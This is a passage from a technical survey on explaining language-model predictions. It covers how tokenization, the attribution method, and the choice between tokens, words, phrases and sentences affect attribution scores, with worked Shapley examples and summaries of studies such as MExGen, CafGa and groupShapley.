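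On either account, a change of tokens isn't evidence of a revision. Someone studying how a model edits a draft, or where a wrong answer departs from a right one, should decode both versions and normalize the spacing before comparing them. Otherwise, a search for the first wrong token, like the one Tan and colleagues ran, could stop at a word that is the same in both answers, and the analyst would compute an attribution for a difference that readers can't see.

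### Prefixes and suffixes

Token scores are easy to over-interpret when the tokens look like meaningful parts of words. If a model labels "uninteresting" as negative and "un" gets the highest score, the model seems to be applying a rule about negation. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) tested how much such splits matter, using 2,089 English words that express negation through a prefix or suffix, such as "unintended" and "effortless".

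Tokenizers often fail to separate negative affixes from the rest of the word. BERT's tokenizer splits "anticlinal" into "anti", "clin" and "al", but GPT-4's splits it into "antic", "l" and "inal". Truong and colleagues counted a split as correct if the negative affix was its own token. They then gave three models two solved examples and asked whether each word contained negation.

| Model | Correct splits | Accuracy on negated words | Correct splits with a hyphen | Accuracy with a hyphen |
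|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xxl | 75% | 86% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 89% | 93% | 92% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 66% | 77% | 98% | 96% |

GPT-4 was the most accurate on ordinary words even though its tokenizer kept fewer affixes whole than Flan-T5's, and Truong and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between correct splits and accuracy. The last two columns are for words written with a hyphen, as in "un-intended". Accuracy rose for all three models, by 19 points for LLaMA-2. The gain could come from correct splits or from the hyphen itself, which marks "un" as a prefix. Retokenization would separate the two effects by giving the model "un" and "intended" as tokens with no hyphen between them.

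Two of their other tests suggest that the models rely on knowing the whole word. In the first, they attached affixes to invented words, as in "dis-roagly", and the tokenizers isolated the affix. The models still recognized the negative words only 43% to 63% of the time, mostly because affixes such as "re-" and "di-" are negative in some words and not in others. In the second, they collected 330 real words that have no negative meaning but start or end with a token that looks like a negative affix. Flan-T5 classified 96% of these correctly despite the misleading token.

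Truong and colleagues also computed Integrated Gradients for Flan-T5. When the task was to judge a word's sentiment, negative affixes received high scores in the examples they show, particularly where the affix turned a positive or neutral root into a negative word. When the task was to say whether the word contained negation, they saw no clear pattern, and credit was spread over the pieces of the word whether or not it was split correctly. These are selected examples, with no ablation to confirm them, but they are a good reason not to treat a high score on a prefix such as "un" as proof that the model uses it to detect negation.

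In Turkish, one word can contain what English expresses in a clause. For example, "gelmeyecekti", roughly "was not going to come", consists of "gel" (come), "me" (not), "yecek" (future) and "ti" (past). *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) compares small models that process Turkish as whole words, as characters, or as morphemes, which are the meaningful parts of words. With morphemes as tokens, the sentiment explanations gave high scores to negation suffixes, and the part-of-speech tagging explanations scored endings for case, number and tense higher than stems. A whole-word model has no separate token for "me", so its explanations can't score that suffix separately.

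The splits also affected performance. When finding names and dates, the morpheme model reached an F1 score (a measure combining precision and recall) of about 0.75, compared with 0.70 for characters and about 0.5 for whole words. But on film-review sentiment, whole words did about as well as characters, at around 85% accuracy, because a few common words such as "berbat" (awful) are enough to classify most reviews.

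The Turkish and English studies made different comparisons, so their results don't conflict. Truong and colleagues used already trained models and compared words that the tokenizer happened to split well with words that it split badly. Altinok trained a separate model for each kind of split, and the character model for sentence tasks also had a different architecture. Altinok's results show that morphemes can be good units to train on in Turkish, and the heatmaps show what those particular models used. Neither shows that an existing model relies on morphemes, or that splitting its input into morphemes would give a more accurate explanation. Doing so would give the model an unfamiliar split, with the risks that Ghosh and Jyothi measured.

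### Preferences of the attribution method

The attribution method can also produce a misleading score. To measure this, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, to classify randomly labelled sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas. Because the models could only guess, the highest-scoring token should fall equally often on every position and every symbol over many test sequences.

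The attribution was not spread evenly. Kamp and colleagues measure the unevenness as a Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for perfectly even to 1. They distinguish *position bias*, a preference for certain places in the text, from *lexical bias*, a preference for certain tokens. Of the six methods they tested, the plain gradient, which takes the rate of change at the real input without following a path, usually had the strongest position bias. On BERT it scored between 0.39 and 0.53 on three datasets, while Integrated Gradients scored between 0.11 and 0.23. On ModernBERT, when the input was strings of full stops and commas, the plain gradient reached 0.66 and strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated Gradients was much more even across positions there, but it picked full stops more often than commas.

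The bias also depended on the model. Averaged over the six methods, ModernBERT had more lexical bias than BERT on all three datasets and less position bias on two, with a tie on the third. A model trained on random labels may still react more strongly to some tokens or positions than to others, so an uneven explanation could be accurate. Kamp and colleagues therefore also compared the methods with one another on the same models, where disagreement can't come from the model alone. For position, the method that differed most from the rest was also the furthest from an even spread in all six combinations of model and dataset. For lexical bias, this was true in four of the six.

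Deletion tests did not reveal the problem. Removing tokens hardly changes the output of a model that is guessing, so every method, including the plain gradient, scored close to zero.

Kamp and colleagues then used real text and tested the models on detecting statements about cause and effect, which they could do almost perfectly. Each causal text had three causal sentences, and the dataset included every set of three in all six orders. If one sentence in a set has the strongest cue, it appears in each position equally often, so the explanation's top score should also fall in each position equally often. BERT's explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially for texts with no causal statement. For ModernBERT on the causal texts, the bias was 0.11 with Partition SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, and 0.01 with LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered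 copies of the text.

Reordering is useful alongside retokenization because it moves words while leaving nearly all their tokens unchanged. In the film review, the analyst could put "3 out of 10" before the sentence about the photography and check that the prediction is still negative. If the credit moves with the rating, a preference for the end of the text can't explain it. If the credit stays at the end, on "pleasure to watch", the rating's original score is doubtful.

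Retokenization can trigger position bias in an attribution method. Splitting an early word into four tokens instead of one shifts every later token by three positions, so a method that favours certain positions may return different scores even if the model treats both splits alike. The analyst should therefore run at least two attribution methods on the same splits. If both sets of word scores change in the same way, the model's computation has probably changed, but if only one changes, the method is the more likely cause. Two gradient-based methods may share a bias, so it is better to pair one with a method that removes words and reruns the model.

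## Combine subword scores into word scores

The retokenization check added token scores together to get word scores. An analyst could instead average the token scores within each word or keep the largest, and the choice of rule can change which word scores highest. Another option is to group the tokens before scoring, so that the method always adds or removes the whole word.

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) points out that most attribution methods have no standard way to combine scores across units. The sum of two tokens' attention weights, for example, isn't necessarily meaningful, because one token may be useful only when the other is present. Shapley values make it easy to group tokens before scoring them, because they are defined for any set of units, including groups of tokens that are always added or removed together.

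### Adding, averaging or taking the largest

Adding subword scores suits methods whose token scores sum to the change in the model's output. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) does this for classifiers that detect biased sentences in news. It scores tokens with SHAP, a software library that estimates Shapley values, then adds up the scores within each word. This keeps the total score the same, which averaging or taking the maximum within each word generally doesn't.

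Taking the largest score suits a different question, whether any part of a word matters. *Learning to Explain* (2026) compares attribution methods with words that people marked as important, and gives each word the highest score among its tokens, so a method can identify a marked word by scoring any one of its tokens highly. All the methods then have scores for the same list of words, but splitting a word differently can still change its highest score, even though the paper describes the evaluation as invariant to differences in how methods split words.

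Averaging subword scores stops a word from gaining credit merely because the tokenizer cut it into more pieces. But a word with one informative token and three uninformative ones loses three quarters of its credit.

In the "Catalonia" example from Hong and colleagues, the whole word scores 6.38. Adding the two token scores overshoots this by about 1, and averaging them gives 3.72. Taking the larger score comes closest, at 6.16, but one word can't show which rule is best in general. Any single score for the word also hides which subword scored high. Hong and colleagues suggest that a high score on one subword can indicate which piece triggered the model's memory of the full word.

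Some gradient methods return a separate score for every number in a token's embedding, and these must be combined into one token score before word scores can be computed. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that some earlier studies took the mean of these scores, while others took the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The L2 norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the token counted for or against the output. Two analysts who both add token scores can therefore get different word scores if one used the mean and the other used the L2 norm.

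### Why grouping first changes a Shapley value

Suppose an effect appears only when $s$ particular units are all present. If the units join in random order, the effect appears when the last of these $s$ units joins. Each is equally likely to be last, so each receives $1/s$ of the effect.

This covers the general case because any output can be broken down into effects of this kind, with various sizes and signs. If $I(T)$ is the effect that needs exactly the units in $T$, then

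$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S} I(T),\qquad \phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{I(T)}{|T|}.$$

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) gives this equal division and the corresponding weight for a group of units treated as a single unit.

Now suppose $k$ of the $s$ units are tokens of the same word. Adding their scores gives the word $k/s$ of the effect. If the analyst groups them first, the $k$ tokens become one unit, which leaves $s-k+1$ units to share the effect, and the word gets $1/(s-k+1)$. The difference is

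$$\frac{k}{s}-\frac{1}{s-k+1}=\frac{(k-1)(s-k)}{s\,(s-k+1)}.$$

Adding the token scores gives the word a larger share of the effect than grouping the tokens first does, unless the effect uses only one token of the word or lies entirely inside the word. In those two cases, the shares are equal.

Suppose a sentiment model reads "very unhappy" as the three tokens "very", "un" and "happy". Negative numbers mean negative sentiment. "Very" alone contributes −0.5, all three tokens together contribute a further −6, and no other combination has any effect. Each token gets a third of the joint effect, so the token scores are −2.5 for "very" and −2 each for "un" and "happy".

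| Rule | "very" | "unhappy" | Total | Stronger word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the token scores | −2.5 | −4 | −6.5 | "unhappy" |
| Average the token scores | −2.5 | −2 | −4.5 | "very" |
| Take the largest in size | −2.5 | −2 | −4.5 | "very" |
| Group the tokens first | −3.5 | −3 | −6.5 | "very" |

Adding the token scores makes "unhappy" the stronger word only because it consists of two tokens. Grouping those tokens splits the joint effect equally between the two words, at −3 each, and "very" is then stronger because it also contributes −0.5 alone. Grouping changes the score of "very" too, even though it is a single token in both methods. Averaging gives the same order as grouping here but loses 2 points of the total.

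All four rules agree if every word is a single token. Adding and grouping also agree if every effect involves either tokens from only one word or at most one token from each word. When the analyst groups the tokens of every word, an effect that involves $m$ words gives each word $1/m$ of its value. An effect that needs two tokens from each of two words gives each word half under both rules. Averaging and adding rank words in the same order if every word has the same number of tokens.

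Integrated Gradients has the same problem. Its score for any group of inputs on the same path is the sum of their separate scores. If the joint effect is a product of three inputs and the reference input is all zeros, each input gets a third of the effect, so "unhappy" again gets two thirds.

Ablation counts joint effects more than once, so adding its scores can exaggerate a word's effect much more. "Un" and "happy" each score −6, which sums to −12, but removing the whole word changes the output by only 6. The average and the largest score both happen to give the correct −6. If either token alone were enough to produce the effect, both would score zero, like the two facts about the lawyer in Palm Coast, and no rule for combining them could recover the effect of removing the word.

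### Choosing between the two Shapley scores

In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) compared the two methods on tabular data, where a group might be all the features that describe a driver's car. They proved that adding up the scores of a group's features gives the same result as scoring the group as one unit if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the features in different groups are statistically independent.

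They then broke these conditions in simulations with ten features. Adding products of two features from different groups to a linear model made no difference, as the formula above predicts for effects with one unit in each group. Correlation between groups did make a difference, because their method replaces absent features with values that the present ones make likely, so a feature can affect the result by helping to predict another. Something similar can happen in text, where a model may guess a missing token from its neighbours.

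A nonlinear model with effects between pairs of features from different groups showed a large gap between the two scores even when the features were independent. The scores should have been identical, because each effect used only one feature per group. Jullum and colleagues estimated the averages by random sampling, and error in those estimates may have caused part of the gap.

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) also shows that subtracting one score from the other cancels two-way effects between groups. It proposes using the remainder to measure more complex effects between groups. For text, a large gap between a word's two scores would suggest that several of its tokens act jointly with other words.

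Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer adding individual scores, since the sums do not always equal the groups' Shapley values and take longer to compute. With 50 features in five groups, grouping first reduces the number of terms by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. Grouping also makes sense for subwords because a writer can remove "unhappy" but would not normally leave "un" behind. Adding is still reasonable if only token scores are available, or if the analyst wants to see how credit is divided within the word.

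Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, instead score a group using only the effects that include every unit in it. The group gets a share $|S|/|T|$ of each effect, where $S$ is the group and $T$ is the set of units in the effect. "Unhappy" would get two thirds of −6, or −4. This equals the sum of its token scores, whereas treating the word as one unit gives −3. If "happy" had an effect without "un", the word's score would not include it, and the scores of all the words would no longer add up to the output.

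Those partial effects help show whether a group is a sensible unit. Zheng, Deng and Zhang measure what share of the total strength of effects involving a group comes from effects that include the whole group. With a BERT model, "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.74 in one film review, and "rivaling blair", which cuts the name "Blair Witch" in half, scored 0.43 in another. These are only two examples, but in tests with known functions the measure averaged 0.95 for groups that always acted together and 0.01 for groups that never did. An analyst could apply the same measure to the tokens of a word, but a high value wouldn't guarantee that adding and grouping agree. In the invented example, "unhappy" scores 1, the maximum, and the two rules still give −4 and −3.

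### Why absolute values behave differently

Signed Shapley values add up to the same total however the analyst groups the units, but the total of their absolute values can change because scores of opposite sign cancel when combined.

Suppose "happy" alone contributes +4 and combining "un" with "happy" contributes a further −7. If the two tokens split the −7 equally, "un" scores −3.5 and "happy" scores +0.5. Adding these scores gives −3 for "unhappy", the same as treating the word as one unit from the start, because the whole effect lies inside the word. Adding their absolute values gives 4. Taking the largest signed score gives +0.5, which makes "unhappy" look mildly positive, so an analyst who uses the maximum has to decide whether to compare signed or absolute values.

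Absolute values are useful for ranking words over many texts, where a word might raise the output in half of them and lower it in the rest. *TopEx* (2023) first combines token scores into a word score for each text, then adds the absolute values of those word scores. In this example, "unhappy" would contribute 3 to the ranking if the analyst added its token scores before taking the absolute value, as *TopEx* does, but 4 if the analyst took the absolute value of each token score first.

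A share of the total absolute credit is especially sensitive to the choice of unit because regrouping can change both its numerator and its denominator.

### An audit of simulated product choices

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024; revised 2026) tests what language models respond to when they stand in for customers. In the main example, flight A costs \$200 and takes five hours, and flight B costs \$350 and takes two. The model has to answer with a single letter. The output to explain is the log-odds of "A", which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "A" to the probability of "B".

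The flight prompt has 49 units in what Mohammadi calls the *word game*. Each price, travel time, remaining word, line break and punctuation mark that follows a value is one unit. An underscore replaces an absent word. The audit adds the units in 1,000 random orders to estimate their Shapley values. It groups tokens into words before scoring because a researcher chooses words and models differ in how they split the same text.

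The *attribute share* is the total absolute score of the two prices and two travel times, divided by the total absolute score of all the units. For a model called Muse Glimmer, it was 11.2% on this question. The unit with the most credit was the "B." at the end of the instruction to answer "A or B." But on the ten flight questions where one flight was better in one respect and no worse in the other, all four models in the audit gave the better flight a probability above 0.9, so a low attribute share doesn't mean that the models ignore prices.

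Other changes to the prompt affected the answer without appearing in the list of words. When Mohammadi inserted four invisible characters after the question, Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531. Adding a fifth lowered it to 0.500. The word game has no unit for spacing, so it can't score these characters, and the audit tests them separately. Mohammadi chose this case to show that the choice can change even when the flights stay the same. The four characters shifted the log-odds by about 0.4, compared with 3.25 for raising the price of flight A by \$150. They changed which answer was more likely because the original probability was already close to 0.5.

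Mohammadi then changed only the grouping, using one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, and the same 16 flight questions. The last column below shows what the attribute share would be if every unit had equal credit. Mohammadi gives this figure for the 49 units, and the other two follow from the same arithmetic.

| Units | Number | Median attribute share | Share with equal credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word separate | 49 | 19.1% | 8.2% |
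| Ten spans, with each value joined to the words around it | 10 | 40.8% | 40% |
| The four values, and all other text as one unit | 5 | 64.7% | 80% |

The prices and travel times went from a minority of the credit to a majority, even though neither the model nor the prompts changed. Both regroupings raised the share on all 16 questions. Other choices mattered much less. The median share stayed between 16.4% and 24.6% when the underscores were replaced with nothing or with random tokens, or when the answer was measured as a probability or its logarithm.

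Mohammadi explains the two increases separately. In the ten-span version, a price's score also includes the credit for neighbouring words such as "costs". In the five-unit version, opposing scores cancel inside the large unit and joint effects are split differently. If an effect needs one price and nine other words, the price gets a tenth of it when every word is a separate unit, but half when the nine other words form a single unit.

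The 64.7% is less impressive when compared with equal credit. With 49 units, the four values had more than twice their equal share. With ten they had almost exactly their equal share, and with five they had less. Mohammadi warns that the 8.2% equal share for 49 units is only arithmetic, not a threshold for a good result, and the same applies to the equal shares for ten and five units. But the increase in the values' share isn't evidence that the model relies more on prices than the word-level scores suggested.

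Pooling the other text does not always raise the attribute share either. Mohammadi constructs a case with one attribute $a$ and two other units, $b$ and $c$. Alone, $a$ contributes 1 and $b$ contributes −⅓, and all three together contribute a further −1. The Shapley values are ⅔, −⅔ and −⅓, so the attribute has 2/5 of the absolute credit. If $b$ and $c$ are merged into one unit, $a$ is assigned half of the joint −1 instead of a third. Its score falls to ½, the merged unit scores −⅚, and the attribute share drops to 3/8.

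The measured increases come from one model and one type of question, and Mohammadi says they are not a general bound. The ten-span figure also covers words other than the prices and times. Mohammadi recommends reporting every share with the units used to compute it, and adds that a larger share doesn't make the model a better substitute for a customer.

### Removing whole words from speech

Mohammadi's test shows how much the answer can depend on the unit, but not which unit gives more reliable scores. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, tested the reliability of attribution scores for models that classify recordings. They trained the same speech model nine times, with different random starting points, on three kinds of task: identifying the speaker, the speaker's gender and the intent of a spoken command.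 The nine versions were almost always correct and almost always agreed, so Shen and colleagues assumed that they relied on similar parts of each recording. A reliable method should then highlight similar parts for all nine. They measured this similarity as the proportion of the top-scoring 20% of positions that two versions shared.

The problem of small units is extreme in audio, where one second contains 16,000 values. The researchers tried two gradient-based methods and two methods, ablation and LIME, that alter pieces of the input as short as 10 milliseconds. They then averaged the scores over each word, using software that matched the transcript to the recording. On the command task, where particular words should matter most, agreement still did not exceed 0.6 for any combination of method and input.

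Agreement on commands was much higher when ablation and LIME altered whole words from the start. The improvement was smaller for identifying the location in a command than the action or object. Shen and colleagues suggest that removing 10 milliseconds of sound has a tiny and noisy effect because the neighbouring sound carries much of the same information. As in the case above, where either token is enough and both ablation scores are zero, averaging the scores can't recover the effect of the whole word.

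Altering whole words didn't give consistently reliable results for speaker or gender, where the evidence is probably spread over the entire recording. The measure tests only whether explanations agree, and the explanations for all nine models could agree and still be wrong. The advantage may be smaller in text, where a word usually has a few tokens rather than thousands of values, as in audio.

The choice of rule seems to matter little in some cases. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) looks at prompts that contain several solved examples and scores each example as a unit. For all the attribution methods, adding the token scores gave the same overall trend as taking the largest. Averaging the embeddings in an example and scoring the result as one unit also made little difference, except for one gradient method on one task. This last test changes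 how the method calculates gradient scores but doesn't add or remove whole examples, so it isn't the Shapley regrouping described earlier. Given these results, an analyst should compare the rules on the task at hand before assuming that they disagree.

### What software does by default

The default unit varies between libraries. INTERPRETO, an open-source library for explaining language models, returns word scores unless the user asks for tokens or sentences. In the paper *INTERPRETO*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) explain that subword and special tokens can be hard to interpret. They list Captum, Ferret, Inseq and SHAP as having no setting for choosing between tokens, words and sentences.

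Users can sometimes group parts of the input even when a tool has no setting for it. Captum accepts units defined by hand, as in the lawyer example. Shen and colleagues used its *feature mask*, a list that assigns each part of the input to a group, to alter 10 milliseconds of audio at a time. But the study of news bias, which used SHAP's text explainer, had to add up the token scores in a separate step.

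A setting called "word" may combine token scores or remove whole words, and its name doesn't show which. To find out, the user can explain the same text at both the token and the word setting. If every word score equals the sum, the average or the largest of its token scores, the program is probably combining them. The text should include several words that the tokenizer splits, since the rules can't differ on a word with one token. If a perturbation method estimates scores by random sampling, the user should also run the same setting twice to avoid mistaking sampling error for a different rule.

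## Choose between words, phrases and sentences

Sentences take far less computation to score than words. Ten sentences have 1,024 possible subsets, while 200 words have 2^200, or about 10^60. Removing a sentence also usually leaves more natural text than removing a word.

Scoring whole sentences hides which parts of them affected the output. If a review ends "I saw it with my sister on a wet Sunday and would give it 3 out of 10", a high score for that sentence doesn't show that the classifier used the rating. A score near zero can also mislead. In "The photography is lovely but the plot is a mess", the two halves may push the output in opposite directions by similar amounts, so the sentence scores near zero even though both halves mattered.

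Phrases are a compromise between words and sentences, and are most useful where a word's effect depends on its neighbours. Suppose "not" alone changes a positive-sentiment score by −0.5, "bad" alone changes it by −2, and combining them adds a further 3.5. The Shapley values are then +1.25 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad". The phrase's own score of +1 shows that the model treats "not bad" as mild praise, which neither word's value shows.

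### Early work on phrases and sentences

Contextual decomposition (Murdoch and colleagues, 2018) scores phrases inside an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. It separates the network's activations into a part that comes from the phrase and a part that comes from everything else, so "not bad" can get a positive score while "bad" alone gets a negative one. HEDGE (Chen and colleagues, 2020) needs only the model's outputs. It starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it where the words on either side interact least, scoring each piece along the way. If "not bad" is split late and scores positive, and "bad" then scores negative, the model has probably combined the two words.

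*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that contextual decomposition requires access to the network's internals, which many commercial models don't allow, and that HEDGE struggles with long texts.

In 2020, Rychener and colleagues argued for using sentences as the unit of explanation, using a dataset they had built. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compared sentences with tokens on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, using four models from the BERT family. The researchers trained each model twice from different random weights and measured how much the top-scoring 25% of units overlapped between the two versions. With SHAP, the top sentences overlapped more than the top tokens for all four models on the reviews and abstracts, but less for all four on Wikipedia.

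Some of their other figures are harder to interpret because the lists differ in length. For BERT on film reviews, the two training runs gave identical lists of top sentences in 53% of cases, but never identical lists of top tokens. Lists of three sentences can easily match exactly, which lists of fifty tokens almost never do. Zafar and colleagues also compared the trained model with a copy whose final layers had random weights. A good method should give different explanations for the two models. The sentence lists had nothing in common in 49% of cases, compared with 8% for the token lists. Two random selections of three sentences from twelve have nothing in common 38% of the time, so short lists have an advantage on this test.

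The clearest gain from using sentences was in repeatability. When Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on the same model and text, the top sentences were more consistent than the top tokens for every model and dataset. This is probably because SHAP was allowed a little over 2,048 model runs per text, enough to cover every subset of up to eleven sentences. When they instead added up token scores to get sentence scores, sentences often varied more than tokens.

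### From sentences down to words

An analyst can use units of different sizes in the same explanation. MExGen, a method Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose for explaining summaries and answers drawn from a supplied text, starts with large units and divides only the ones that matter most.

1. Split the text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. To find phrases, a program cuts up each sentence's grammatical tree until no piece exceeds a maximum length, then rejoins some of the short pieces. The analyst can exclude punctuation and standing instructions.
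2. Choose a number that measures how much the output changes. If the model's probabilities are available, this is the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer. If only text is available, it is a measure of similarity between the new answer and the original.
3. Drop some of the large units, run the model again, and use the results to calculate a score $\xi_s$ for each unit.
4. Rescale the scores so that they run from −1 to 1:

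$$\psi_s=2\,\frac{\xi_s-\min_j \xi_j}{\max_j \xi_j-\min_j \xi_j}-1.$$

The method selects the units that are among the $k$ highest and also reach a set threshold. It then replaces the selected units with their phrases or words, keeps the others whole, and scores the mixed list.

Step 3 has three options. The simplest is to remove one unit at a time. C-LIME, a version of LIME, alters only a few units at once and uses about five or ten runs per unit. L-SHAP approximates Shapley values using only nearby units.

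Scoring sentences first and then dividing only the highest-scoring ones into words can take far fewer runs than scoring every word. At ten runs per unit, a text of 20 sentences with 20 words each would take 4,000 runs to score word by word, but only 200 to score by sentence. If the analyst then divides the top two sentences into words, scoring the resulting list of 18 sentences and 40 words takes another 580 runs, for a total of 780.

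To test faithfulness, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scoring units first and measured how quickly the output moved away from the original, stopping when 20% of the tokens were gone. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, which automatically divides a text into spans of tokens. All three versions of MExGen did better in seven of eight model-dataset combinations. The largest gap was for Llama 3 answering questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where MExGen scored 55 to 57 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. The exception was Flan-UL2 summarizing CNN and Daily Mail articles, where MExGen scored about 32 and PartitionSHAP scored 33.2.

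These results don't show how much the choice of unit contributed, because the two methods also calculate scores differently. In one test that used the same units for both, C-LIME clearly beat Captum's standard version of LIME, so the algorithm alone can make a difference. Removing one unit at a time was only slightly worse than C-LIME and L-SHAP.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked two language models to rank the units of a text by their importance to the summary the model had written. C-LIME was more faithful than the models' own rankings in all six comparisons. The margin was widest for the small Granite 3.3 (17.3 against 7.1) and narrowest for the much larger DeepSeek-V3 (14.1 against 13.5).

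Boyle and colleagues point out that because MExGen starts with large units, it can miss important words in units it never divides. This could happen with the sentence about lovely photography and a messy plot, because its two halves cancel out. It could also happen with two sentences that state the same fact, if the analyst removes them one at a time. The rescaling gives the lowest score a value of −1, so a sentence that counted strongly against the output normally stays whole too. The analyst can select such sentences by hand.

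### Letting users set the boundaries

CafGa, a tool by Boyle and colleagues, lets users define their own segments by starting from words, sentences or paragraphs and then separating any phrase that interests them. It removes segments at random and collects ten answers from the model for each altered prompt. It counts how many answers meet a condition, such as containing the word "no", and estimates Shapley values from the counts. It also plots how the result changes as it removes the top segments or adds them back. The plot counts words rather than segments, so users can't improve the result just by making the segments larger.

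In a worked example, GPT-4o mini correctly declines to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who doesn't like raw meat. Scoring whole sentences picked out the two that contain these facts. To check whether the model had picked up that tartare was the *only* dish, the user then scored phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish" separately. The relevant phrases scored highly, and the measure of fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Some of that rise is expected, because smaller segments allow the test to remove the decisive words without the rest of the sentence.

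Boyle and colleagues then had ten people create explanations with CafGa. Four machine-learning specialists compared some of these with explanations from MExGen and PartitionSHAP, and chose the one that best informed them about the model's reasoning and correctness. They chose the human-made explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. They chose the human-made explanation most often, 75% of the time, on questions that require combining several facts.

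These percentages come from only about 40 choices, made by four judges across ten sets of explanations. The judges were rating helpfulness, and segments that match a reader's own view of the task may seem helpful whether or not the model relied on them. Making good segments also takes some skill. Participants without machine-learning experience rated the tool's ease of use at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for the others, though both groups said it helped them understand the model.

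### Tokens, token pairs and span pairs

Some tasks require a model to compare two texts, and a score for each word can't show which parts the model compared. For example, "A man playing guitar on stage" contradicts "A man playing banjo on the floor" because "guitar" conflicts with "banjo" and "on stage" with "on the floor". *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) tests explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans on two such tasks. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, it makes the same decision about a claim and a piece of evidence.

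They tested two fairly small models, BERT and BART, and based each kind of explanation on Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients. This gives 12 comparisons. They made the span pairs with an algorithm that finds clusters of strongly connected tokens, then averaged the token-pair scores within each span pair.

Removing three spans changes more text than removing three tokens, so a fair comparison must account for length. Sun and colleagues therefore matched the number of distinct tokens across the three kinds of explanation in the tests that involved removing, keeping or displaying text. They measured four properties and used two tests for the first, faithfulness.

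| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: comprehensiveness | Remove the top units and check whether the prediction changes | Tokens best in 7 of 12 comparisons, token pairs in 5 |
| Faithfulness: sufficiency | Keep only the top units and check whether the prediction stays the same | Span pairs best in 7 of 12, tokens in 3 |
| Agreement with people | Compare the top tokens with the ones that human annotators marked | Both kinds of pair better than single tokens |
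| Simulatability | Train a second model to predict the first model's outputs, with and without the explanations | Span pairs best in 9 of 12, with a gain of up to 7.9 F1 points |
| Complexity | Measure how concentrated the scores are on a few units | Tokens and span pairs about equal, and both simpler than token pairs |

Span pairs won on most measures but never on comprehensiveness. Sun and colleagues attribute the exception to the extra words in a span, which often have little effect on the prediction. If an explanation can remove only ten tokens, several may go to words like "on" and "the". The same words may help with sufficiency, because a phrase is closer to normal text than scattered single tokens. But on FEVER, both kinds of pair had trouble beating randomly chosen tokens on sufficiency, so a win there may be weak evidence of a better explanation.

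The test of agreement with people probably favours pairs, because the annotators had marked interactions between the two texts. Single tokens often did worse than random on this test. The experiment did not include explanations that scored single spans, so comparing single tokens with span pairs mixes the effects of size and pairing. Comparing token pairs with span pairs shows the effect of size better. In that comparison, span pairs were less comprehensive, agreed better with the pairs people marked and had simpler scores.

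### How many runs an explanation needs

Methods that remove pieces of the input learn only a limited amount from each run of the model. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, use information theory to calculate the minimum number of runs. If $k$ of $d$ units matter, identifying them means choosing among $\binom{d}{k}$ possibilities. If each run supplies at most $C$ bits of information, the number of runs $T$ has to satisfy

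$$T\ge\frac{1}{C}\log_2\binom{d}{k}.$$

If the information required stays above what the runs can supply as the problem grows, the probability of error approaches 1. This holds for any algorithm, including one that uses earlier results to choose each run.

The formula suggests that moving from sentences to words requires fewer extra runs than the number of subsets implies. Identifying three important units takes 6.9 bits with ten sentences and 20.3 bits with 200 words, so words need about three times as many runs if each run is equally informative. If every unit matters and the analyst wants a precise score for each, the minimum number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units, so 200 words need about 20 times as many runs as ten sentences.

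Common methods need more runs than the theoretical minimum. In a simulation with 12 units, two of which mattered, an exhaustive search began to find the right pair close to that minimum, while regression methods like those in LIME and KernelSHAP needed more runs.

Karakaya and Ercetin also varied the size of the units directly, using a photograph of an astronaut. In place of a neural network, they used a simple function that summed the brightness of the face and added random noise. With 300 runs, the scores located the face well when the picture had far fewer than 150 regions, and failed as the number of regions approached 300. At 300 regions, the regression has as many unknowns as observations, so the regression may have contributed to the failure along with the theoretical limit.

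Grouping words into sentences reduces the number of runs by giving up information about which word mattered. MExGen recovers some of that detail by analyzing individual words only in the top sentences, which works if the other sentences contain nothing important.

Grouping words only partly solves the problem of interactions. LIME and KernelSHAP fit the output as a sum of separate contributions, and effects that depend on several units don't fit this form. Karakaya and Ercetin added such effects to a simulation with no random noise. As these became about as strong as the separate effects, the regression methods kept identifying the wrong units. Joining "not" and "bad" into a phrase would put their interaction inside one unit, where it causes no error. But in the restaurant example, the model has to combine tartare in one sentence with raw meat in another, so the interaction is still between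 units even when each unit is a whole sentence.

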